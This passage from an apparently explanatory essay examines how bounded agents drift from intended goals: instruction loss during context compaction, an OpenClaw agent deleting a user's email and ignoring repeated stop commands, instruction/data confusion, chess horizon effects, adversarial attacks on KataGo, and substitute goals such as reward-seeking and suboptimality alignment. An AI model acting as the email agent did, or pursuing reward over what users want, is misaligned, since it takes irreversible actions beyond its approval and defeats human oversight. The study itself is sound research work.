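With s = 5, the share is 60% among 100 other tokens, 13% among 1,000 and 0.15% among 100,000. To keep a constant share, the score must rise by about 2.3 each time the context becomes ten times longer. This shows why good behaviour in a short test may not carry over to a long task. The calculation does not predict how quickly a particular model will drift, because a real model has many attention operations and can learn to give instructions very high scores.

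When a context is nearly full, many agents use *compaction*, which replaces earlier text with a summary. This lets an agent work much longer, but the summary leaves things out, and the model that writes it must predict what will matter later. If an instruction has a 95% chance of being kept in each compaction, it has a 36% chance of remaining after 20 of them.

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, described a case of this in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an AI agent that ran on her own computer, to sort her email. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), she said she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing until she approved. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the same routine had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, which triggered compaction, and Yue wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process.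 It began deleting messages and kept going while she repeatedly told it to stop, until she ran to the computer and intervened there.

Reports disagree about how much was lost. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The explanation also depends on Yue's own account, and she was not sure it was complete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed something. The loss of the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages. The program may not have passed new messages to the model until the current run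 finished, but none of these accounts establishes the cause.

If Yue's explanation is right, a memory limit caused the agent to pursue the wrong aim. The agent was still good at finding and deleting old email, but it no longer had the condition that made this acceptable, and a more capable model with the same gap would have deleted the messages faster.

The simplest remedy is for the scaffold to keep standing instructions outside the summary and copy them word for word into the context after every compaction. For actions the user can't undo, building the rule into the tool is a stronger safeguard. If the email program deletes nothing without the user's confirmation, the rule holds even when it is missing from the model's context. Developers also need to test agents on tasks long enough to trigger compaction, which Yue's small test inbox apparently never did.

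### Instructions and data in one stream

An agent that remembers every instruction must still recognise which parts of its context are instructions. When it reads an email for a user, it receives the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens. The sentence "Send the report to the whole team" might be an order from the user or part of an email the user wants summarised. In a standard transformer, each word starts with the same vector in both cases, so the model has to infer from the surrounding text whether the sentence is an instruction to follow.

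Ordinary software often avoids this problem by keeping commands and data in separate channels. A program can send a database a command with a blank in it and supply the value for the blank separately. The database then treats that value as data even if it looks like a command. A language model has no equivalent separation because it processes all its input in the same way.

Developers usually put markers around the user's text and train the model to give it priority. If the markers are reliable, the policy class contains policies that treat the user's text differently from other text, so any remaining failure comes from training. Without markers, an order and a quoted sentence can give the model identical input, as the two messages about the account did for the email filter.

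An evaluator can measure how well a model separates instructions from documents by putting the same harmless request in the user's instructions in one test and in a document in another. A model that separates them well carries out the request only in the first test. Suppose a model carries out 95 of 100 requests when they are instructions, and 38 of those 95 when they appear in a document. It has separated the other 57, or 60% of the 95. The evaluator needs to report both the 95% and the 60%, because a model that follows hardly any requests could get a high separation percentage without being useful.

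*ASIDE* (2025) proposes building the distinction between instructions and data into the architecture by rotating the vector of every data token by a right angle before the first layer. Instruction tokens keep their usual vectors. In two dimensions, a word with the vector (3, 1) as an instruction would have the vector (−1, 3) as data. Each token's vector therefore indicates its role, and the model doesn't have to find a marker that may be thousands of tokens away.

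Such a mark makes the right policy easier to learn but does not guarantee that the model will learn it. The surrounding program must still label the text correctly, and training must teach the model what the labels mean. The two roles also overlap in some requests. If a user asks an agent to follow the steps in a repair manual, the manual is data that contains instructions, and the agent should follow the ones that serve the user's request and ignore the rest.

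## Limited search

A policy can have all the information it needs and still choose badly because it considers too few future moves. Chess programs were an early example. A program cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions it has reached, mostly by counting pieces. Moves beyond that depth do not affect its choice.

### The horizon effect

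*Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) called the errors caused by limited search depth the *horizon effect*. If a program finds a loss it can't prevent, it may sacrifice other pieces to delay the loss until it falls beyond the depth of the search.

Suppose a pawn is worth 1 point, a bishop 3 and a queen 9, and the opponent is about to capture a bishop that can't escape. The program looks three half-moves ahead: its own move, the reply and its next move. It can make a quiet move elsewhere or push a pawn to attack the opponent's queen.

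| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Program's next move | Change in material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | Takes the bishop | Anything | −3 |
| Pawn attacks queen | Takes the bishop | Takes the queen | +6 |
| Pawn attacks queen | Takes the pawn | Anything | −1 |

The program assumes that the opponent will choose the worst reply for it, so it values the pawn move at −1 and the quiet move at −3. It gives up the pawn, but the bishop still can't escape. If a second pawn can attack the queen, the next search compares −2 with −4, and the program gives up that pawn too. When it runs out of such moves, it loses the bishop anyway, for a total of −5 instead of −3. Its objective is correct, but someone watching the game might think it was trying to lose pawns.

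A deeper search reliably avoids this error only when the sacrifices that fit within it would lose more than the doomed piece is worth. A program that looks 2n + 1 half-moves ahead has room for n sacrifices before the real loss. If each sacrifice loses c points and the doomed piece is worth V, the program prefers the sacrifices whenever nc < V. If it has enough pawns to sacrifice, the program in this example must look nine half-moves ahead to be sure of avoiding the error, because at seven the two options tie. Chess positions have about 30 legal moves on average, so a full search to nine half-moves covers about 20 trillion lines of play, compared with 27,000 for three.

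Programs of the 1970s reduced such errors with a *quiescence search*, which follows captures beyond the normal depth until the position settles. This would catch the error above, because the delayed loss is a capture. *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) gives an example that it misses. Black's pawns are about to trap White's bishop. The program, searching three half-moves ahead, pushes a pawn to attack a knight, Black takes the pawn, and the bishop retreats to a square where no capture can win it. Black's next pawn move traps the bishop there, but the quiescence search ignores that move because it isn't a capture. On its next turn the program finds the threat again and would probably give up a rook for a bishop to postpone it. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and turn a winning position into a hopeless one.

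He also described an opposite error, in which a program takes a small gain now because a larger one lies beyond its search depth. In one position, White can advance a pawn and force Black to give up a knight to stop it from becoming a queen. If White made two quiet bishop moves first, Black could not trade the knight for the pawn and White would get the queen, but a search of three half-moves is too short to find this.

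Berliner argued that programs of this design could never reach master level, because the best of them looked about five half-moves ahead and a master sometimes needs to look 14 or more. He underestimated how much faster computers would become. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with a handwritten scoring rule and a deep search (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025, *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic*).

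Searching deeper has not entirely removed the problem. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which the weaker side built a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break. Stockfish, a leading chess program, searched 11 billion positions and still gave a score equivalent to a winning chance of more than 99%. Its score stayed that high for over 100 moves, and the game ended in a draw. A neural network that Monroe and Chalmers had trained judged the position a probable draw without any search. This is one hand-picked game, but it shows that even a search of billions of positions can stop before the mistake in its scoring rule becomes visible.

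### A chess network that does not search

A network can learn to predict what a search would find instead of running the search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates, using about 15 billion examples. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

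In a tournament between programs, the largest network reached an Elo rating of 2299, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the examples. That gap corresponds to an expected score of about 9% for the network against Stockfish. Memorising positions can't explain the network's strength, because new games quickly reach positions that are not in the training data. The network also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, only 1.3% of which began from a position it had trained on.

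More parameters helped, but by less each time:

| Parameters | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 2025 | 88.9% |
| 136 million | 2259 | 94.5% |
| 270 million | 2299 | 95.4% |

Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed, since extra layers might let a network do more steps of something like a search. Puzzle accuracy rose unevenly from 55% with 2 layers to 81% with 16, then fell slightly with 32. The researchers are unsure whether a larger network of the same kind would ever match Stockfish.

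The network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Ruoss and colleagues also suggest that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do, and that people tend to resign lost games, while programs play on and make the network finish them, which it was surprisingly bad at.

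One reason is that the network can't detect repetition. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network's input describes only the current board. It can therefore repeat moves in a winning position until the game is a draw. As a workaround, the researchers added a check outside the network that sets the predicted chance of winning to 50% for any move that would complete a third repetition. This avoids some draws, but the program still can't plan ahead to stop an opponent from forcing one.

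The network can also take longer than necessary to win. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves needed, but the researchers recorded all such cases as a 100% chance of winning. A mate in three and a mate in five therefore receive the same score. In one game, the smallest network could have forced mate in three but chose a move that led to mate in five. Since the network has no memory of its earlier moves, it can also switch back and forth between winning plans. Each extra move is another chance for a mistake. If each move has a 1% chance of losing the winning position, a player who needs five moves wins 95% of the time, and one who takes 60 moves wins 55% of the time.

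The workaround for this fault reintroduces search by using Stockfish. If the network and Stockfish both give each of the network's top five moves a win probability above 99%, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish rates highest.

The 100% figure is the correct chance of winning with perfect play. It causes no problems for Stockfish, which can find a mate and follow it to the end, but it misleads a policy that chooses each move separately and doesn't remember its plan. Designers sometimes compensate for such limits by changing the agent's reward. For example, a foraging agent with limited planning depth collects more food if it is also rewarded for exploring.

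Hamara and colleagues found both faults in SOLIS, a chess program that turns each position into a vector and prefers moves that shift the vector in the direction from losing positions to winning ones. SOLIS searches up to five half-moves ahead, keeping only a few moves at each step. In one game it reached a winning endgame but allowed a draw by repetition. In another, it had several winning moves available on many turns in a row and still drew. This short search did not fix either fault, because SOLIS also has no record of earlier positions and scores every forced mate as a certain win, whether it takes one move or 20. SOLIS isn't fully independent evidence, since it uses Ruoss and colleagues' input format and a sample of their data. Hamara and colleagues suggest treating dithering more directly, by making the program prefer shorter wins.

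### The same network with and without search

The gap between the chess transformer and Stockfish doesn't measure the value of search alone, because the two programs also differ in training, design and input. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero allow a cleaner comparison. Both have a *policy network*, which suggests moves directly, and a *value network*, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. Normally they combine the two in a *Monte Carlo tree search*. This adds one position at a time to a tree of possible continuations, and explores most often the moves that the network recommends or that have scored well so far. Ruoss and colleagues tested each program with 400 such steps per move and with each network alone:

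| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's. With gaps that large, the policy networks alone would score on average about 2% and 4% against the same programs with search. The value network plays better than the policy network partly because using it already involves a one-move search, in which the program tries each legal move and evaluates the resulting position.

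A chess program's strength also depends on how it divides its search time. Stockfish had a rating of 2711 when it spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move separately, and 2935 when it had 1.5 seconds for the whole position. With about 30 legal moves, the total time is roughly equal, but in the second case Stockfish could spend most of it on promising moves.

A better network can replace some of the search. Leela's value network alone came within 52 rating points of AlphaZero with search. Monroe and Chalmers built a transformer whose attention can account for chess relationships between squares, such as sharing a diagonal. It chose moves in a single pass and was rated 48 points higher than Ruoss and colleagues' largest model, while using about a thirtieth of the computation. How much performance drops without search therefore depends on how well the network suits the task. More search doesn't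 always help either, since some translation systems produce worse translations when they use exact search.

### Planning inside a network

A program without a separate search procedure may still plan inside its network. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

The networks in these studies have three recurrent layers, which run three times before each move. They have no built-in search algorithm or model of the game's rules, and learn only by reinforcement learning.

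In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in one such network using *linear probes*. These are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it, whether it would push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and the network replaced some that turned out to be blocked.

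To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers made levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the network's activity to mark the short route as one the agent would never take. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. With random changes of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%.

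*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) found that a probe could predict box movements 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. Six *thinking steps* at the start of a level, during which the network sees the same board repeatedly and cannot move, raised the success rate by 4.7%.

The extra time helped mainly by preventing greedy moves. The agent earns 1 point for placing a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.1 per step. On levels that it could solve only with six thinking steps, the agent placed its first box about four steps too early without them, which could make the level impossible to finish. The same network made the better choice when it had time to extend its plan, so an observer who saw only the early placements could wrongly conclude that it cared more about placing a box than about solving the puzzle.

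Limited planning can also produce useful behaviour that looks wasteful. The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although it lost points for every step. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level, and the agent's plan improved faster during them than at other times. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, the agents replaced much of the walking with waiting. These results are good evidence that the agent was usually gaining time to plan, though a few circles may have been accidental.

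Researchers disagree about whether this planning counts as search. Bush and colleagues think it strongly resembles a search that works from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues reserve the word for a process that generates several plans, estimates the value of each and picks the best. They could not find such values in the network and concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search in this sense. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later described part of the mechanism. Some parts of the network's state store future moves, and its learned weights extend these moves square by square from boxes and goals. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

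The question matters for alignment because Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a learned optimiser requires a search guided by an internal objective. The Sokoban network makes plans and acts on them, but nobody has yet found an internal objective that it uses to compare its plans.

Extra thinking also has a limit. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output stage so it could handle larger boards, then tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved every corridor on grids up to 15 squares wide and failed on wider ones, however many thinking steps it had.

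### Superhuman Go programs and a weak opponent

The best Go programs combine a strong network with a large search and play far above human level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent could query KataGo's network during training, which took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. It loses to human amateurs, but it won most of its games against KataGo.

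The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack from game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

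More search made KataGo only slightly harder to beat. A *visit* is one step of its tree search, and about 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the weak opponent |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from 50 games each, so they could be off by ten percentage points or more. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer. The search probably helps so little because it uses the same network to choose which moves to examine and to score the resulting positions. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search tends to examine few of the moves that capture it. This failure resembles the horizon effect, but searching much deeper only partly fixes it.

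*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. For one of them, KataGo's developer had already added positions from the attack to a small share of the program's training games. The improved program never lost to the original opponent, but newly trained opponents beat it. One won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

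KataGo and an attacker then took turns training against each other for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's training games played against the attacker. KataGo learned to beat nearly every attack it had trained on, but the final attacker still won 42% of games when KataGo searched with 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended KataGo, won 81% at 512 visits. More search did defend against this attacker, whose win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits.

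The third defence was a different architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to evaluate. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, whose attention can connect distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players. The original attacker, which had not been trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, but an attacker adapted to it won 78% at 65,536 visits.

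These results make KataGo's architecture an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, because a program that trains only against itself may never face an opponent who builds such positions. If so, the failure starts as estimation error, much as in CoinRun, and search is too weak to correct it. But a small change to the training levels helped CoinRun agents a great deal, whereas KataGo trained on thousands of games against ring attacks and still lost to new versions of the attack that human players find no harder to defend against.

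## Why a bounded agent may be given, or acquire, a different goal

If an agent can't look far enough ahead to find a distant reward, its designer can reward something closer. The agent then pursues a different goal from the designer's, but may achieve more of what the designer wants. Training could also produce a substitute goal that no one chose, because a simplified goal can be easier to store and quicker to apply than the intended one.

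### The optimal reward problem

Most researchers in reinforcement learning use the designer's objective as the agent's reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward as one more part of the agent to design. Let F(h) be the designer's score for a history h, which is everything the agent observed and did in its lifetime. The agent A learns or plans using an *internal reward* r, which may differ from F. The *optimal reward problem* is to find

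r* = argmax E[F(h)], over all rewards r that A can use

The expectation averages over the environments the agent might meet and the histories it produces in them when it uses r. Bounded optimality is a standard for an agent's whole program, but here the program stays fixed and only its reward changes.

If the candidates for r include the designer's own objective, the best internal reward scores at least as well as that objective. It scores better only if the agent falls short when it pursues the designer's objective directly. An unbounded agent can follow any policy, including the best one, so Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) conjecture in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a different reward gives it no advantage.

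### A forager with limited foresight or sight

Sorg and colleagues simulated a bird looking for worms on a 3 × 3 grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and the bird can change rows only in the left column. One worm lies at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm and 0 otherwise.

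In the first experiment, the bird could see the worm and planned a fixed number of steps ahead. Walking from the end of the top corridor to the end of the bottom one takes six steps, eating takes another, and receiving the reward takes one more, so the bird has to plan eight steps ahead to anticipate the reward from any position. If it plans fewer steps ahead, there are positions where every plan seems to earn nothing, and the bird moves at random until the worm comes within range.

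The researchers added a bonus for actions that the bird had not taken recently:

r = β_E × (1 if the bird has just eaten, 0 otherwise) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. Repeating an action immediately earns no bonus, while repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9β_c. The designer's own reward corresponds to β_E = 1 and β_c = 0.

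For each depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the weights that led the bird to eat the most worms. At depth 0, the bird does not plan, so it acts at random regardless of its reward. At depth 8 and above, the designer's reward already produces the best behaviour. At depths 1 to 7, the bonus helped a great deal. In some cases, a bird with the bonus ate at least as many worms as one that looked two steps further ahead without it.

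In the second experiment, the bird had effectively unlimited look-ahead but could see a worm only when standing on it. It also could not remember which corridors it had checked.

| Bird | β_E | β_c | Worms per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 |
| Random actions | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 |
| Best internal reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 |
| Unbounded: also remembers where it has looked | – | – | 0.1153 |

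With the designer's reward, the bird ate fewer than two worms on average in 200,000 steps, far fewer than a bird acting at random. It gets stuck because it plans as if its current observation were all that mattered. Once it has found a worm in a corridor, its model of the world keeps predicting worms there, but the next worm is always in a different corridor. The bonus solves this by drawing the bird away from places it has just visited. With the best weights, the bird ate at about 65% of the unbounded bird's rate.

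Those weights are far from the designer's. Eating a worm adds 0.147 to the bird's reward, while repeating an action last taken ten steps ago adds 0.89, about six times as much. Someone who inspected the reward without knowing the bird's limits might think the designer had made a mistake.

### Rewards for other limits

The same approach worked for agents whose model of the world was wrong in other ways. In one of Sorg and colleagues' environments, a dark room covers two cells that the agent can't tell apart. With the designer's reward, the agent kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best internal reward penalised the agent for going where its model had recently made errors, so it walked round the room. This raised its rate from 0.0138 to 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0903 for the best agent that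 avoids the room. In another environment, a fan blew the agent away from the worm, and a similar reward raised the rate from 0.0335 to 0.0806. Each reward also worked nearly as well in the other environment, which suggests that it compensated for the agent's weakness rather than just fitting one layout.

The time an agent has to learn can also limit it. Singh and colleagues placed an agent in a grid with two boxes, where it could eat only immediately after opening a closed box. In one version, the boxes contained no food for the first half of the agent's life. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one gave a slightly higher reward for opening a box than for doing nothing useful. The agent therefore practised opening boxes before there was anything to eat, and ate more over its lifetime than an agent rewarded only for eating. Some other reward functions made the agent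 open boxes even more often, but it then didn't take the time to eat.

These worlds are small, and the researchers found the rewards by simulating many lifetimes and counting how much the agent ate. A designer who can't measure the intended objective as reliably would have trouble finding a good substitute, and might choose one like the reward that kept the agent too busy to eat.

### How training might produce a substitute goal

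In these experiments, people set up the search for a better reward. Hubinger and colleagues argue that gradient descent could do something similar by itself, favouring a learned optimiser whose internal objective differs from the specified one if the model scores well in training.

This argument assumes that the model does its own search. Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when training would produce one that does. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. The selector has P bits to spend on a task with N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Producing a model that does x bits of search in each situation costs f(x) bits, and the selector divides the rest among all N. Each situation then gets a total of

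(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose the selector must use 10 bits to add each bit of search. Adding one then takes 10/N bits of tuning from each of N situations and gives each 1 bit of search, so it is worthwhile only if N is above 10. Varied tasks therefore favour search, though Hubinger and colleagues admit that many of the model's assumptions are questionable. The evidence from trained networks is also thin, since even the Sokoban network has no known internal objective.

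If a model performs search, a lack of capacity can lead to approximate alignment, where the model's objective is close to the specified one but not identical. When outcomes are certain, an approximate objective causes misalignment only where it changes the ranking of plans. If the specified score is the square of a positive number, for example, a network that uses the number itself as its score will choose the same plans. A larger network may reduce the number of cases where the ranking changes.

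A proxy can also save computation when the model runs. Suppose a model can afford 1,000 operations per decision. Scoring a plan takes 250 operations with the specified objective and 10 with a proxy, so the model can compare either 4 plans or 100. If the true values of the plans are random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of n plans has an expected value of n/(n + 1), which is 0.80 for 4 plans. Now suppose the proxy gives the true value of a plan 90% of the time and an unrelated random number otherwise. The plan that scores best out of 100 then has an expected true value of

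0.9 × 100/101 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.94

Training would favour the model that uses the proxy, even though the other model searches by exactly the right objective.

However, a model can save the same computation by using the proxy without adopting it as a goal. Chess programs count pieces because this is a quick way to estimate who is winning, but a program that finds a forced checkmate will sacrifice any number of pieces to get it. The program uses the proxy only as a shortcut when it can't calculate the result directly. If a model rarely has time to check the result during training, its training scores may not show whether it treats the proxy as a shortcut or as a goal. The difference would appear later, when the model has time to check.

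Hubinger and colleagues also expect training to favour goals with shorter descriptions. Engineers often penalise large weights, and networks tend to fit simple functions even without such a penalty. A limited number of parameters strengthens this tendency. Suppose two goals score equally well, and each extra bit of description halves the chance that training finds a goal. If one goal's description is 10 bits shorter, training would be about 1,000 times as likely to find it as the other.

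The length of a goal's description depends on what the model can already represent. A language model trained on human writing probably has some representation of what people mean by their requests, so a goal that refers to it might have a short description. A small difference in score can also outweigh simplicity. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels made agents much more likely to seek the coin, although "go right" was presumably still the simpler rule.

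Limits on running time should favour goals that take little computation to pursue. Most networks have such a limit built in, because they must finish computing before they produce an output. But Hubinger and colleagues expect penalties on running time to make learned optimisers less likely, because training can store ready-made rules instead if search takes too long. They conjecture that no circuit with the fewest possible layers or gates for a problem can be a learned optimiser. A strict enough time limit might therefore remove the search along with the pressure to simplify its goal. The pressure towards substitute goals could then be strongest at intermediate limits, just as the bonus helped the bird most at intermediate limits, but no one has measured this in trained networks.

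A weaker version of the argument applies even without a learned optimiser. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motivation as a pattern that favours actions predicted to lead to some result. This definition describes behaviour and doesn't require a goal-like mechanism inside the network. Training can still favour a simple substitute motivation over a complicated intended one. The argument about saving computation is harder to apply here because it depends on a model that compares plans.

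### Varied training and reward-seeking

Seeking reward is a substitute goal that could work in almost any training task. A model with this goal works out what its grader will score highly and does that. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and doesn't require the model to reason about how high scores would serve some other aim. It adds that several related goals have the same advantages, so evidence against narrow reward-seeking would not rule out the others.

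Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common in a model. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it was very unlikely at the start.

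A small calculation shows why training in more environments might favor a general tendency to seek reward over habits specific to each environment. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates divided equally among N environments. Each update multiplies the strength of the habit specific to that environment by 1.01, and does the same for the general tendency. Each habit starts at a strength of 1 and the general tendency at 0.001. With one environment, both grow by the same factor, so the habit stays 1,000 times as strong. With ten environments, each habit gets 100 updates and reaches 2.7, while the general tendency gets all 1,000 and reaches 21.

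This reasoning suggests that training favours general strategies, but not necessarily reward-seeking. Doing what the user asks also works in many environments, and training would strengthen it in the same way wherever the grader rewards what the user asked for. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only where the grader rewards something else, or if the model was more inclined towards it to begin with. Direct evidence is still mixed, since the effect was found in an OpenAI model but vigji could not reproduce it in Olmo 3.

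### Natural selection and human wants

Human wants are the standard example of a substitute goal. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies, but most people want things like food, sex and company. Hubinger and colleagues describe evolution as the selector and the human brain as a learned optimiser. They suggest that choosing not to have children may show a conflict between evolution's objective and the brain's.

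Limited understanding could explain why evolution produced these wants. Singh and colleagues cite an argument by Samuelson and Swinkels that a person who fully understood the causes and statistics of the world would leave the most descendants by aiming directly to do so, while someone without this understanding does better by wanting intermediate things such as food and sex. A prehistoric human could not calculate how one more meal would affect the number of their grandchildren, but hunger was a quick and usually adequate guide to when to eat.

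A substitute can fail when the environment changes. In 1983, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, whose brown, shiny, bumpy glass resembles a female's wing cases. Responding to colour and texture presumably worked well before there were bottles. The beetles show how a simple cue can stop leading to reproduction, but they may simply follow a reflex, which would make them more like the email filter than like a learned optimiser.

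The comparison between evolution and machine learning has other weaknesses. Hubinger and colleagues do not expect it to survive close scrutiny, and offer it mainly as an illustration. They point out that evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, and that this adds to the pressure for a compact brain design. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights directly, so the pull towards simple goals may be weaker. Early humans also had no concept of genes, so selection could not favour people who valued them, whereas a language model can read descriptions of its intended objective during training. Contraception is also recent, so people's failure to maximise their descendants comes partly from unfamiliar conditions and not only from limited brains.

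### When the limit is lifted

An internal reward that suits a limited agent may be wrong for a more capable one, because the solution to the optimal reward problem depends on the agent. Sorg and colleagues had to search for new weights at every planning depth. If an engineer upgrades the agent without changing its reward, the results can get worse.

The bird that couldn't see its worms shows how. Suppose an engineer gives it the unbounded bird's memory, plus a planner that anticipates how its bonuses will change, but leaves the weights at 0.147 and 0.989. Foraging efficiently involves only 22 combinations of observation and action, so the average of 1 − 1/c can't exceed 21/22. The bird's reward per step is then at most

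0.989 × 21/22 + 0.147 × 0.1153 ≈ 0.961

The bird could instead repeat a circuit of 44 different combinations, walking into walls and trying to eat in empty cells, without ever eating a worm. This would earn

0.989 × 43/44 ≈ 0.967

The upgraded bird scores higher on its own reward if it never eats than if it forages as efficiently as possible. Its best plan would probably include some worms, but it would gain little by eating them often. Sorg and colleagues did not test such an upgrade, so this is a prediction from their formula. The original bird doesn't follow the circuit, since it eats a worm about every 13 steps.

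Designers can sometimes avoid the problem with *shaping rewards*, which guide the agent without changing which policy is best. If the bird can see the worm, the designer can reward each step that brings it closer and deduct the same amount for each step away. A bird with a short look-ahead then reaches the worm, and if it later gains a longer look-ahead, it still takes the shortest route. But Singh and colleagues point out that shaping would not help the bird that can't see its worms. That bird already follows the best policy according to its mistaken model, so only a reward that changes which policy is best can make it move.

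A goal a model acquired in training is harder to correct because nobody wrote it down. In the earlier example, a model limited to 1,000 operations did better with a proxy. The next table adds a higher limit and an unfamiliar setting in which the proxy is right only 30% of the time.

| Operations per decision | Specified objective | Proxy, right 90% of the time | Proxy, right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
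| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 100,000 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

When the model can search more, the specified objective becomes a better goal than the proxy, and a model that kept the proxy gains almost nothing from the extra search. An operator can create this situation just by letting a trained model reason for longer.

It is uncertain whether real models behave this way. If a model uses the proxy only as a shortcut, then with more time it would check its plans against the intended objective and improve. Further training with the larger search budget might also correct the goal, since pursuing the specified objective would now score higher. But training would have to change the goal gradually, and it might just make the model better at pursuing the proxy. Sorg and colleagues' experiments show that a substitute goal can help a limited agent. It is still an inference that a trained network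 would acquire such a goal and keep it after the limit is removed. Researchers could test this by training models with a small search budget, raising the budget, and measuring whether the models still pursue the proxy when it conflicts with the specified objective.

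## How a policy's limits interact with a flawed reward

A policy's limits can hide a wrong goal, because a policy that can't find the harmful way to pursue that goal may behave just as its designer wants. Limits can also cause cheating, when a policy can't do a task but can find another way to score well on it. Making a policy more capable therefore sometimes increases cheating and sometimes reduces it.

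### Good behaviour that depends on a mistake

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose internal objective is to minimise the amount of matter in existence. The robot wrongly believes that the dirt it collects ceases to exist, so it cleans thoroughly and scores well throughout training. If it later learns that the dirt is still in its bag, it loses its reason to clean.

This is suboptimality alignment, in which a misaligned model behaves well only because of some defect. The defect here is a false belief, but it could be missing information or too little computing time. Training may preserve the defect, since a robot with the same goal and a better grasp of physics would score worse.

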